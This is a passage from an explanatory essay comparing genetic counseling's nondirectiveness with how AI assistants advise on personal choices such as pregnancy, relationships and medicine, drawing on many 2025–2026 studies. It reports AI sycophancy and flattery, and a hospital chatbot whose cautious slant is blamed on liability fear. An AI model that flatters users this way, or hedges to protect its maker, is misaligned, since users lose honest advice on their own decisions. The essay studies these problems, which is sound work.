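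|---|---|---|---|
| "Should abortion be legal?" | Neutrality on public controversies | Explain the main views without taking a stance | A developer or user, by explicit instruction |
| "Should I end this pregnancy?" | Restraint about the user's own choice | Help her think without deciding for her | Nobody |
| "Does my positive screening result mean the baby has it?" | Honesty about facts | Explain what the result means, whatever she hopes to hear | A developer or user, by explicit instruction |

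The middle row is based on the assumption that the rule against making decisions for users applies beyond friendships and romance. If it does, OpenAI protected restraint about personal choices more strongly than honesty. A developer (a company building its own product on OpenAI's models) could have the assistant argue against affirmative action without telling users that this was a change from the default, and could have it conceal which model it was based on. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI has promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own behind-the-scenes instructions.

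An assistant can follow one of these rules and break another. It could refuse to take a position on abortion law and still describe Down syndrome so gloomily that the user feels she has no choice. Or it could tell a man that it favors legal euthanasia, then help him think carefully about his dying father's care without pushing him in either direction.

Honesty also limits how much an assistant can hold back. A couple who have misunderstood a one-in-four risk need someone to correct them, and "only you can decide" doesn't do that. In a 2025 example from OpenAI, a user who has cheated asks whether his girlfriend will ever forgive him. The assistant should not comfort him by saying it is sure she will. In the approved reply, the assistant says it can't predict this and offers to talk about rebuilding trust. Anthropic's constitution also rules out white lies.

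### Did the companies borrow from counseling?

The companies do not name genetic counseling as an influence in these passages. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI credited scientific objectivity and deliberative discourse for its approach to neutrality, and the February 2025 announcement compared the model to a "high-integrity human assistant". Anthropic compares Claude's reticence on divisive issues to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. These are ways of dealing fairly with people who disagree, so they suit a question about euthanasia law better than a personal question about a boyfriend.

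The August 2025 statement has the closest link to counseling. OpenAI reported working with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries, including psychiatrists, and with clinicians and researchers who study how people use computers. It was also setting up an advisory group of experts in mental health and youth development. Some of these people probably knew Rogers's ideas, and "guiding—not deciding" would fit in a handbook of client-centered therapy. But OpenAI consulted them mainly about users in mental or emotional distress, and it didn't attribute the break-up rule to any of them.

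## Do AI assistants steer people's personal decisions?

AI assistants sometimes steer people's personal decisions, but probably much less often than people follow their advice. Most people say they follow a chatbot's personal advice, though many of them might have done much the same thing without it. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, talking to a chatbot changed some decisions and had no measurable effect on others. Researchers have hardly studied whether chatbots affect the decisions that genetic counselors deal with.

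### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. The 2,302 participants, a representative sample of UK residents, each talked for 20 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

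The chatbot gave the control group some advice about hobbies, and 59.5 percent of them said they had followed it. So part of the 75.6 percent probably reflects people's general willingness to try suggestions, or to tell researchers they have.

People were not much more careful when more was at stake. Even among those with the most serious problems, 62 percent reported following the advice. But few participants had problems like a prenatal diagnosis, because the researchers did not recruit patients and most people raised fairly minor issues. People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that some did things they would not otherwise have thought of.

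The advice did not improve how people felt any more than a chat about hobbies did. Those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group right after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely both to take advice and to feel better. In every group, about 6 to 8 percent developed noticeably worse symptoms of anxiety or depression.

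The chatbot in this trial was somewhat safer than the ordinary product, because a second program screened its messages and replaced any that looked harmful. The researchers later judged that 0.09 percent of the messages might have contained harmful advice. Well-being is also an imperfect measure of advice, because a frank conversation about a failing marriage could make someone miserable for weeks and still help them decide well.

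### Following advice without changing course

Suppose a woman has already decided to leave her job when she asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot tells her that leaving sounds reasonable, and she leaves. She followed the advice, but it did not change her decision, and whether she is better off depends on what she does next.

Advice steers people only if it changes their decisions, so to detect steering, researchers have to compare people who get advice with similar people who decide alone. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues had no group that faced the same problems without a chatbot, so it shows how many people said they followed the advice but not how many decided differently because of it.

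Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human advice in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. They entered people in a lottery for a real £97 prize and asked how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, about a quarter of whom were the human advisers.

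People found the chatbot much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and it wrote about eight times as many words. But donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, since the chatbot group gave £4.60 less than the group without advice.

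Maier and colleagues point out that when advisers suggested an amount, the chatbot's average (£36.70) was close to the humans' (£35.90). Yet when the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it adapted to what the user seemed to want. A genetic counselor might see this as respect for the client's values, but it could equally be sycophancy.

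That explains why the chatbot and the human advisers had similar effects, but it doesn't explain why people who got advice from either one answered much like people who got none. The simplest explanation is that most people already knew roughly what they wanted to give, since their first answer strongly predicted their last.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Someone who planned to give £30 and heard that £30 was generous would be following advice without changing their plan. The participants in the first trial also brought open-ended problems, which leave more room for suggestions. A man who sleeps badly may have no plan, so he can follow a suggestion to stop drinking coffee after lunch without abandoning an earlier decision.

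A chatbot can also change individual decisions without changing the average. If it leads one person to raise their donation from £10 to £30 and another to lower theirs from £50 to £30, the average donation is still £30.

### Moving toward the middle

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested for that kind of movement. They gave each of 1,500 people ten tasks chosen at random from 30, including investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. Each person said which way they were leaning, then made the decision without a chat, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

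The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, so two people facing the same choice got different considerations depending on which way they said they leaned. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent predicted that this would push people further apart.

Instead, the conversations brought the two sides closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. The two sides moved significantly closer in 10 of the 30 tasks and significantly further apart in only one. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's flattering replies still contained enough useful information to make people reconsider. Accuracy improved slightly on tasks with a right answer, which supports this explanation. On the other tasks, people became more confident that they had chosen well, but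 this can't be checked because those tasks had no right answer.

These results show that an ordinary chatbot can change people's decisions, and not always in the direction they were already leaning. But the tasks were much less personal than a decision about a marriage or a pregnancy, and the researchers defined the options in advance.

### Steering by approval

A sycophantic assistant steers people by approving of what they already want to do. Susan Michie's team counted encouragement from genetic counselors as directive for a similar reason. The assistant can steer people without having a view about which option is better. If it tells one woman that she is right to leave her husband and another that she is right to stay, both become more likely to do what they were considering. A reviewer who only counted how often it recommended each option would find the recommendations balanced and miss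 this influence.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI models questions that included requests for advice and descriptions of harmful or dishonest plans. The models approved of what the user had done or wanted to do 49 percent more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was at fault. In 2,000 cases where the vote had gone against the writer, the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time.

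Maier and colleagues object that Reddit users are unusually argumentative, so the forum may be a harsh standard. But they found a similar gap with ordinary people as advisers. ChatGPT affirmed the user's choice in 87 percent of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 47 percent. Both ChatGPT and the human advisers almost never challenged a user openly.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model that was either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25 percent more "in the right" and were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel.

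A neutral, machine-like tone was as persuasive as a warm one, and replies were equally persuasive whether people believed they came from an AI or a person. People who considered the adviser objective were influenced more. A company could therefore make its assistant sound impartial without making it less influential.

These experiments measured what people intended to do, without checking whether they later apologized. They also had no comparison group that didn't chat with a model, so some of the difference may have come from the other model making people more contrite than they would have been on their own.

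The studies by Cheng and by Conlon and Schwardmann agree more than they first seem to. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, it did less to bring people's decisions together, and they ended up about as far apart as without any chat. So in both studies, approval pushed people toward what they already favored. It is unclear how often useful information outweighs that push. A chatbot may have less information to offer about a quarrel than about an investment, because it has heard only one side and knows nothing else about the people involved. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a right answer.

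The two studies also had different results on whether people like sycophancy. Cheng's participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found the extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable. But Cheng compared a typical level of sycophancy with very little, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with an exaggerated level, so people may like about as much sycophancy as they now get.

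High ratings are weak evidence of good advice. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026), raters such as teachers, coaches and counselors compared replies to people struggling with self-discipline, without knowing who had written them. They preferred replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 to the most popular replies on Reddit. They also rated GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on most qualities, although they found GPT-4o slightly more sycophantic. The raters judged whether the advice seemed likely to work, but the study did not test whether it did.

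### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined whether an assistant that knows more about someone influences them more. Participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days, and the analysis covered the 992 who finished. One group's chatbot had a summary of a long questionnaire about the user, another's had summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third group's had no personal information.

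On the first day, people in both personalized groups were less inclined to take the advice than people in the third group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may be off-putting. But on that day the second group's chatbot had only instructions to personalize its replies and nothing to remember, so the instructions may have caused the difference. Luettgau and colleagues found a small effect in the other direction, with 77.7 percent of people following personalized advice and 73.6 percent following non-personalized advice. They asked people weeks later what they had done, while Akbulut and colleagues asked at the end of each conversation how people felt about the advice.

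Repeated use had a more consistent effect than personalization. Over the week, people in all three groups became more inclined to take the advice and felt closer to the chatbot. In a final test, the chatbot suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible. The personalized groups accepted no more of the impossible uses than the third group did.

After the five days, people in every group except the one whose chatbot had used the questionnaire said they were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. All three groups used a chatbot, so something else may have caused the drop. If the chatbots did cause it, they could influence a decision without favoring any option. Someone who stops asking her sister for advice about her marriage will hear fewer objections, even if the chatbot is balanced. OpenAI's 2025 rules about real-world ties were meant to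 prevent this sort of isolation.

### Cautious advice before a doctor's appointment

The best evidence that an AI assistant can push real decisions in a particular direction comes from a June 2025 trial at a public hospital in Sichuan, China (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Directional AI Advice*). When patients booked an appointment online, the researchers randomly gave half of them a link to a medical chatbot. They then compared 11,666 visits to the same group of doctors.

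The chatbot was far more cautious about medicines than about tests. It mostly raised these topics unprompted. Patients mentioned diagnostic tests in 8.5 percent of their messages, but the chatbot brought them up in 58.2 percent of its replies. The last column of this table shows how offering the chatbot affected what doctors prescribed or ordered.

| Topic | Chatbot's mentions that included a caution | Chatbot's mentions that recommended it without caution | Change in share of visits |
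|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 90.8% | 3.8% | down 2.2 points |
| Antibiotics | 87.6% | 7.8% | down 1.5 points |
| Diagnostic tests | 3.3% | 94.5% | up 2.7 points |

The share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87 percent. Only 17 percent of the patients who got the link used it. If the link affected only the patients who used it, using the chatbot lowered their chance of a prescription by about 27 points and raised their chance of a test by about 16.

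So the decisions moved in the same direction as the chatbot's advice. The change was largest with doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere, which suggests that patients brought the advice into the consultation. Three to six months later, the effect on prescriptions had disappeared. Patients who had been offered the chatbot were still slightly more likely to have tests, though that result is uncertain.

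Chen and colleagues blame the companies' fear of lawsuits. A company could be liable if its chatbot recommends a drug that harms someone, but the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test. The researchers put the same questions to six other models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and all six recommended tests much more freely than medicines. But the share of medicines they recommended without caution ranged from 10 to 56 percent, and the researchers argue that it would vary less if the models were only reflecting medical evidence.

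That argument shows that design matters, but not that liability is the reason. Doctors in China often overprescribe antibiotics, so a chatbot that warns against them may simply be giving good medical advice. Some of the variation comes from how the researchers classified phrases such as "the doctor may prescribe". The trial did not include a second chatbot with more balanced advice, so it can't separate the effect of the slant from the effect of arriving better prepared.

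Nobody knows whether the patients were better off. Taking fewer antibiotics is probably good for most people, but some patients may have gone without a drug they needed or paid for an unnecessary test. Total spending did not change significantly. Among the few patients who answered a survey, 84.5 percent of those who had been offered the chatbot said they would follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90 percent of the others.

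Financial advice can lean toward caution too. Stanford's Graduate School of Business describes research in which AI models consistently favored safe choices such as savings accounts and government bonds. In 83 percent of replies, the models discussed the need for easily withdrawn money, though only 6 percent of users had raised it. Many users had very little saved, so the advice may well have been good for them.

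In most of medicine, recommending another test is cautious. But a pregnant woman with a worrying screening result has to decide whether to have another test at all. An assistant that recommended amniocentesis as freely as these models recommended other tests would be steering her, even if it never mentioned abortion.

### Tests on reproductive questions

Few published studies test how language models answer questions about reproduction, and most of those check accuracy or safety. Xu, Ji and colleagues describe *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) as the first systematic evaluation of language models on reproductive ethics. They wrote 986 questions based on Chinese regulations for fertility treatment and sperm banks and gave them to eight models in 2025. On the 906 open-ended questions, the share of answers they classed as unsafe or misleading ranged from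 3.75 percent for the full version of DeepSeek-R1 to 29.91 percent for a much smaller version. It was 4.75 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 16 percent for GPT-4 Turbo.

This is weak evidence about nondirectiveness, because an answer could count as unsafe just for contradicting Chinese rules. The scoring also rewarded models for suggesting what to do next, with no penalty for favoring one reasonable choice over another. But it did measure empathy, which supporters of the broad reading care about. A single phrase such as "I understand how you feel" earned credit, yet even the best model earned it on fewer than a third of the questions. Newer models may do better.

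Missing information seems to be a larger problem than dangerous advice. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) examined conversations in Nepali with ChatGPT-4. It found that 0.32 percent of the responses were unsafe, but 58.8 percent were accurate, and 43.8 percent of the accurate ones had other gaps in usability or safety. About a third of all responses were both accurate and free of such gaps. A woman who gets a correct but incomplete answer usually can't tell what is missing.

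Models can give the same facts and still differ in how directive they are, which a test of accuracy alone would miss. *The Role of Large Language Models in Hormonal Contraception Consultation* tested three models on invented patients. All three correctly identified when a patient should not take a particular contraceptive and suggested suitable alternatives. But ChatGPT emphasized making the decision together with the patient, while Gemini gave practical instructions. The study used few cases, and a plain instruction may be right for a patient who can't safely take one kind of pill.

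*Behavioral Coherence* (Sharma, Mampally and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to a test of steering after an abortion. Five models, including GPT-5.4, filled in a questionnaire about abortion stigma on behalf of 627 invented women. In most of the models' answers, worry about other people's judgment was the most prominent problem, though it was the least prominent among the real patients who had originally answered the questionnaire. The models' answers also generally showed women keeping their abortions secret from friends and family, whatever their background. Four of the five models attributed more worry about judgment to Black women than to white women, the reverse of the pattern among real patients.

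The models made these assumptions about imaginary women, and the researchers did not test what the models would tell a real one. But a woman who asks whether to tell her sister could get advice that starts from the same assumptions. Each reply might sound kind, but together they could suggest that telling anyone is risky. Sometimes it is, for instance if her partner is violent. The reproductive health experts who reviewed the results wanted assistants to ask about safety, legal risk and trusted support before discussing disclosure, and a good genetic counselor would ask much the same questions.

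### What remains unmeasured

None of these studies tested what an assistant tells someone who has just learned that her fetus has Down syndrome, or a healthy person deciding whether to be tested for Huntington's disease. It is therefore unknown which facts an assistant would leave out of those conversations, or whether it would lean toward ending the pregnancy in the first case or taking the test in the second.

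The reproductive studies also did not examine whether an assistant's answer depends on how a woman words her question. A researcher could test this fairly easily by describing the same diagnosis of Klinefelter syndrome twice, once as a woman inclined to continue the pregnancy and once as a woman inclined to end it, and comparing the facts in the replies. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that each woman would hear more arguments for what she already favored, but companies may have trained their models to be more careful about abortion than about investments.

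It would be harder to find out whether any difference in the replies changes what people do. Existing experiments either measured real decisions about fairly impersonal matters or relied on people's own reports of what they did or intended to do about personal ones. The longest series of conversations lasted five days, and the researchers chose the topics. Outside experiments, many people consult the same assistant for months about problems they choose, some of them just after bad news, when they are least sure what they want.

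Researchers could not ethically assign a sycophantic assistant to women who have just received a prenatal diagnosis. But a clinic could randomly offer some patients a carefully tested assistant in addition to their usual counseling, much as the Sichuan hospital did. It could record what the patients decided and ask them a year later whether they had understood the choice, felt pressured, or regretted their decision.

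## How far does the comparison with an AI assistant hold?

Until someone runs such a trial, AI companies have to decide partly by analogy how their assistants should answer. Genetic counseling is a useful analogy only to the extent that the original reasons for nondirectiveness also apply to AI assistants. Counselors wanted to limit the power of governments and professionals over private choices, to respect clients' differing values, and to protect their profession. Respect for differing values applies best to AI, while protecting the adviser is an even weaker reason for a company than it was for counselors. Much of this comparison is inference, because the published arguments about neutral AI mostly concern politics or advice in general.

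### Power over private choices

A company that trains a popular assistant can reach more people than any heredity clinic did. OpenAI reports that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week, a figure that Chen and colleagues cite. The company wouldn't need a law or a network of clinics to get more of these people to choose a particular option.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) makes the main published case for restraint on these grounds. A "nudge" changes what people choose without removing any options, as when an employer enrolls workers in a pension plan unless they opt out. Koralus accepts that people will need AI to cope with the number of decisions they face. But he thinks a central authority using AI to nudge them through most of those decisions would create "a kind of soft totalitarianism", however good its intentions. People partly discover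 what they value by making decisions, and societies correct their mistakes because different people try different things. Koralus therefore wants assistants to ask questions, as Socrates did, and leave the judgment to the user. This approach is close to the supportive reading of nondirectiveness.

An AI assistant has no power comparable to that of the eugenicists, who could have people sterilized, or the Polish geneticists, who could withhold an abortion certificate, and the user can close the app. But an assistant's silence doesn't remove the influence of the company that makes it. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that taking no position favors whichever side is already stronger, but that neutrality is still worth approximating. The same may be true in private life, where a woman whose family is pressing her to end a pregnancy gets little help from an assistant that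 takes no position.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) argues that an AI that never persuaded anyone would have to hide the facts most likely to change people's minds. It recommends that AIs give the strongest arguments on each side and that the public have several widely trusted AIs.

The argument from power is therefore a good reason to stop a company from promoting one outcome to all its users, but a much weaker reason for an assistant to avoid telling one user that a plan looks unwise.

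### Differing values

Sheldon Reed refused to advise couples because he didn't know their circumstances well enough. An assistant may know only what a user writes in one sentence, and its users follow many religions and live under very different laws. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) warns that people easily mistake an AI's advice for neutral reason or scientific consensus, even on ethical questions that have no single neutral answer. A user may recognize a counselor's opinion as one person's view but take an assistant's as the view of informed people generally.

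Assistants can also push users toward conventional values. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 models supported people's ability to direct their own lives. In one set of tests, a simulated user had to choose between something very unusual that they cared about, such as palindromes, and an ordinary benefit, such as money. Models lost points if they steered the user toward the ordinary benefit. Anthropic's models did best overall across the six behaviors tested but worst on this one. A model that fails this test might also steer someone away from an unfamiliar religious commitment.

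The case against restraint is that an assistant can ask about the user's values and then reason from them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people who read AI advice on dilemmas favored an adviser that reasoned from their values but recommended a different decision from the one those values had seemed to support. So some people want an adviser to disagree with them, as long as it reasons from their values. Their preference doesn't show that the advice was good, though, and they were only reading about the dilemmas, which is easier than living through them.

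Because people's values differ, an assistant has a strong reason to learn about the user before giving an opinion, and sometimes a reason to give none. As in genetic counseling, this reason is weak when nearly everyone would want the same result.

### Protecting the adviser

AI companies have more to lose from bad advice than most counselors do, because millions of people may receive it and some may sue. Their caution could also benefit users. If half the public saw an assistant as a campaigner for or against abortion, those people might stop using it even for facts about a diagnosis.

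But a reply that protects the company can be bad for the user. The Sichuan chatbot's tendency to favor tests may be an example, if Chen and colleagues are right to blame it on fear of liability. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from a written specification, includes a specification under which the model should not hedge for its own comfort at the user's expense. The model should explain risks the user may have missed and then respect the user's choice.

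The specification's reason is that users have to live with the consequences of their decisions. Seymour Kessler gave a similar reason, among others, for not advising clients. This supports leaving the final decision to the person affected, but it doesn't determine how much an adviser may say beforehand. A company may have its assistant say little to avoid blame, but that doesn't justify withholding help.

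### Differences between counselors and assistants

Genetic counselors train under supervision, while a general assistant learns from text and from ratings of its replies. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with senior counselors on the real cases of 150 couples at risk of having a child with thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder. Three of the models interpreted test reports about as well as the counselors. All four did worse at estimating risk, predicting how ill a child would be, and recommending what to do. The best model, ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking, still averaged 4.58 out of 5 for its recommendations, and newer models have probably narrowed the gap. The experts who scored the answers could see which model had written each one, which may have biased them.

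Good written answers are only part of counseling. Counselors can discuss difficult cases with a supervisor, and an employer can take action against a counselor who bullies clients. Chen and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI models face no comparable professional oversight. Xu and colleagues also found that models rarely cited the rules behind their answers on reproductive ethics, although the scoring accepted any relevant Chinese or international norm. Without those citations, users have a harder time checking the advice.

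A counselor can arrange another test, notice that a client has gone quiet, and phone her the following week, while an assistant generally depends on what the user types and waits for her to write again. The assistant also doesn't impose a break like the one in the British Huntington's clinics, so a user can ask about a resignation letter and send it a minute later. These limits give an assistant reason to be more cautious about decisions that are hard to reverse.

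Both counselors and assistants often hear only one side of a conflict. But a counselor may meet the client's partner or see medical records that correct the family history, while an assistant usually knows the partner only through the user's description. So the assistant should make any judgment about the partner conditional, such as "If he does this regularly, it's controlling."

Commercial incentives differ too, though some counselors also work for businesses. An AI company benefits if a user comes back with every decision, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were more willing to return to a sycophantic model. A genetic counselor usually sees a client once or twice and gains little from making the client dependent.

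One argument for letting assistants be franker is that users can easily get another opinion, so any single opinion influences them less. A client at a public clinic usually gets one counselor, but a user can put the same question to three companies' models in a few minutes.

However, the other opinions may not be very independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time in one dataset and 60 percent in another, about double the baseline or higher. More accurate models tended to share more errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models tested got the same six of 46 hard science questions wrong. Both papers used questions with correct answers, so we can only infer that models' leanings on personal decisions overlap as well. A user can also keep asking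 different models until one gives the answer she wants.

### The argument from scale

A slight lean in an assistant could matter more than the same lean in a counselor because so many people use the assistant. Suppose each counselor moves a certain number of decisions in every 100 toward one option or the other. If these leans average zero, are independent and have variance s², the variance of the average lean among N counselors is:

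s² ÷ N

The average lean of N counselors therefore has a typical size of s ÷ √N, where s is the typical size of one counselor's lean. Among 100 counselors, it would be a tenth of s, because most pushes in one direction cancel pushes in the other. If everyone uses one model with a fixed lean, nothing cancels that lean and the typical size remains s.

If every counselor changes 2 decisions in 100, in a direction determined by chance, a counselor with 500 clients changes 10 decisions, and 2,000 such counselors change 20,000. A model with the same lean and a million users also changes 20,000 decisions, but all in the same direction, whereas the counselors' changes mostly cancel out.

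| Who advises a million people | Decisions changed in either direction | Typical net shift toward one option |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 independent counselors | 20,000 | About 450 |
| 2,000 counselors whose leans have a correlation of 0.25 | 20,000 | About 10,000 |
| One model with a uniform lean | 20,000 | 20,000 |

If a counselor pushes a woman into ending a pregnancy, she is no better off because another counselor pushed someone else into continuing one. The wrong done to her therefore doesn't depend on scale. The argument from scale is about effects on society, such as how many children with Down syndrome are born, which eugenicists also wanted to control.

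The size of the shift is only an illustration, slightly smaller than the rise in testing among patients offered the Sichuan chatbot. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, the chatbot gave more facts than human advisers and stated its opinion more often, but donations did not measurably change. For some decisions the real effect may be close to zero.

### Are counselors' leanings independent?

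Counselors' leanings are probably far from independent. If any two counselors' leans have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average becomes:

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N)

As N grows, this approaches ρs² instead of zero. With a correlation of 0.25, the typical average lean stays at least half the typical individual lean, however many counselors there are.

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation, but counselors share training and culture. Chańska and Grunt-Mejer report that Polish geneticists learn mostly theory and typically adopt the working style of the institution where they intern. They also cite studies that link directiveness to counselors' religion, politics and sex. The average lean may not be zero, as the 1990s survey showed in China, and a lean that a whole profession shares doesn't shrink as the profession grows. Counselors within one country may therefore behave more like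 a single model than the simple formula suggests.

A single model may also be less uniform than the formula assumes. The effects of sycophancy, for example, could largely cancel out across users. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) examined how six models' advice on quitting smoking varied with the kind of person asking.

Using several models doesn't guarantee independent advice. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, gave 11,565 posts from a Reddit relationship forum to four models from different companies. In only 17.8 percent of cases did all four agree on what kind of problem the post described. Yet the wording of all four models' advice leaned less toward leaving the partner than the top human comments did.

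Researchers call dependence on one system "algorithmic monoculture". *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarizes the usual worry that institutions using the same model make the same errors and lose the benefit of having several decision-makers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider this worry overstated. They mainly discuss hiring, where critics fear that one shared algorithm will shut more people out of work. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. This reply doesn't apply to personal advice, because the number of divorces or abortions isn't fixed.

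Their other points carry over better. They accept that several different algorithms can contain more information than one of similar quality, although a single system could in principle combine them. They also suggest that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when everyone uses the same algorithm. An AI company could compare its model's replies across thousands of invented pregnancies and retrain the model if it found a bias. No one can test counselors on that scale or retrain 2,000 of them at once.

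But someone has to look for the bias, and the company may have little reason to publish what it finds. Koralus also warns that personalized nudges are hard for the public to notice because people no longer see the same thing. The argument from scale therefore supports outside testing more strongly than it supports withholding opinions, since an assistant that never gives an opinion can still favor one option through the facts it chooses to present.

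### "Just tell me what to do"

Suppose a woman learns from a diagnostic test that her fetus has Down syndrome. That evening she shares the diagnosis with an AI assistant and writes, "Just tell me what to do."

An assistant that gave only information would describe the condition, list her options where she lives and say that only she can decide. Its reply could be accurate but of little use, because she has asked for help deciding. One geneticist interviewed by Eichinger and colleagues said strict nondirectiveness could be "cruel for the patient", and others said it left most people helpless.

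A recommendation would be "I think you should end the pregnancy" or "I think you should continue." It would answer her question, and a frightened person might be grateful for it. In *Applying and assessing the PEERS model on genetic counseling training in China*, one clinician defended such advice by citing weak social support. Social support does matter, but the assistant has no information about what help this woman would have or how she feels about abortion. Its recommendation would mostly reflect whatever bias its training had produced, and it might give the same answer to everyone who sent a similar message.

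Sturgeon and colleagues object more generally that a model should not make an important life decision for someone in a brief exchange, because her actions are then less fully her own. An adult who asks someone else to decide is arguably also making a choice, but the adviser still needs some basis for deciding, and here the assistant has almost none.

A better reply might begin: "Thoughtful people make different choices after this diagnosis, and I don't know enough about your life to choose for you. I can help you work it out. How long do you have to decide, and what have the doctors told you so far?" The assistant should ask about time early, since the law may limit how late she can have an abortion, and she could lose that option while answering a long series of reflective questions.

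The assistant could then ask what worries her most about continuing the pregnancy and about ending it. It should also ask what she hopes for in each case, because asking only about fears could make both options look unbearable. If she has read that the child will never walk or talk, the assistant should tell her that most children with Down syndrome learn to do both, usually later than other children. It should correct her just as readily if she thinks the medical problems are always minor. Chańska and Grunt-Mejer note that a genetic diagnosis is an imperfect guide to how severe a child's symptoms will be, so the assistant should also say what the test can't show.

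She may want to know how other people have experienced the decision. The assistant could describe parents who are glad they continued the pregnancy and parents who found the care exhausting, along with women who felt relief after an abortion and women who regretted it. It shouldn't suggest that these experiences are equally common unless it has evidence that they are.

The assistant should name people who can help, such as a genetic counselor at her clinic and a family raising a child with the condition. In surveys reported by the National Society of Genetic Counselors (2025), 80 to 90 percent of patients did not believe that a video or chatbot could give them the same information as a counseling session. The society has an interest in that result, but a counselor can also see her records and arrange a heart scan. Where counselors are scarce, referral may not be enough, so the assistant should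 keep helping while she waits for an appointment. Japan, for example, had only 389 qualified genetic counselors in December 2023, according to *Evaluating and Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models for Genetic Counseling Support*.

All this would be too much for one message. If she answers, "I can't think, you choose," the assistant should do more than repeat that the decision is hers. It can recommend a next step without telling her whether to continue the pregnancy: "Call the clinic in the morning and ask for the earliest counseling appointment. Tonight, let's write down the two things you most need to ask."

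### If doctors can treat the condition

Suppose instead that the user has a newborn whose screening result suggests spinal muscular atrophy. The hospital wants to see the baby tomorrow, but the parents are thinking of waiting until he seems ill. The assistant should say, "Take him tomorrow. Treatment works best before symptoms appear." It should then ask whether anything might stop them from going.

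Nearly all parents would want the result that early treatment offers, and waiting could cause the baby to lose abilities he won't regain. In this case, a million users would benefit from an assistant that always leaned the same way. But the assistant should recommend the appointment and leave the choice of treatment to doctors who can examine the baby and confirm the diagnosis. The errors Zhong and colleagues found are a good reason for it not to predict from one screening result how ill he will become.

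### If a partner is applying pressure

The woman with the prenatal diagnosis might add that her boyfriend checks her phone and will throw her out if she continues the pregnancy. The assistant still shouldn't choose for her, but it should be direct about the threat: "He has no right to force this decision. You can ask the clinic to see you alone, and it's safer to contact a domestic violence service from a phone he can't check."

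Van Nuenen's study suggests that assistants may be too gentle in such cases. It examined 153 posts where at least 70 percent of human comments leaned toward leaving, including clear cases of abuse. On a scale of how strongly the wording favored leaving, the top comments scored 0.87, while the four models scored between 0.34 and 0.57. One post described a partner who tracked the writer's location and restricted her friendships. The top commenter called this abuse and told her to leave, while a model asked whether she had tried an open conversation about how his behavior made her feel.

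The models often identified the problem, but even on the 891 posts that all four classified as harmful, their advice leaned much less toward leaving than the top comments did. Van Nuenen tested mostly small, inexpensive models and doesn't treat Reddit as the correct standard. The forum's users reward blunt advice and tend to assume that people have money and somewhere to go.

The assistant has heard only her side, but advising her to see the clinic alone would do little harm if she had misjudged him. Telling her to leave tonight would be riskier, because she may have nowhere safe to stay and he may become violent if he finds out. A specialist service can help her plan. Staying neutral between her and her boyfriend here would make it harder for her to reach her own decision about the pregnancy.

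### If the decision is about a job

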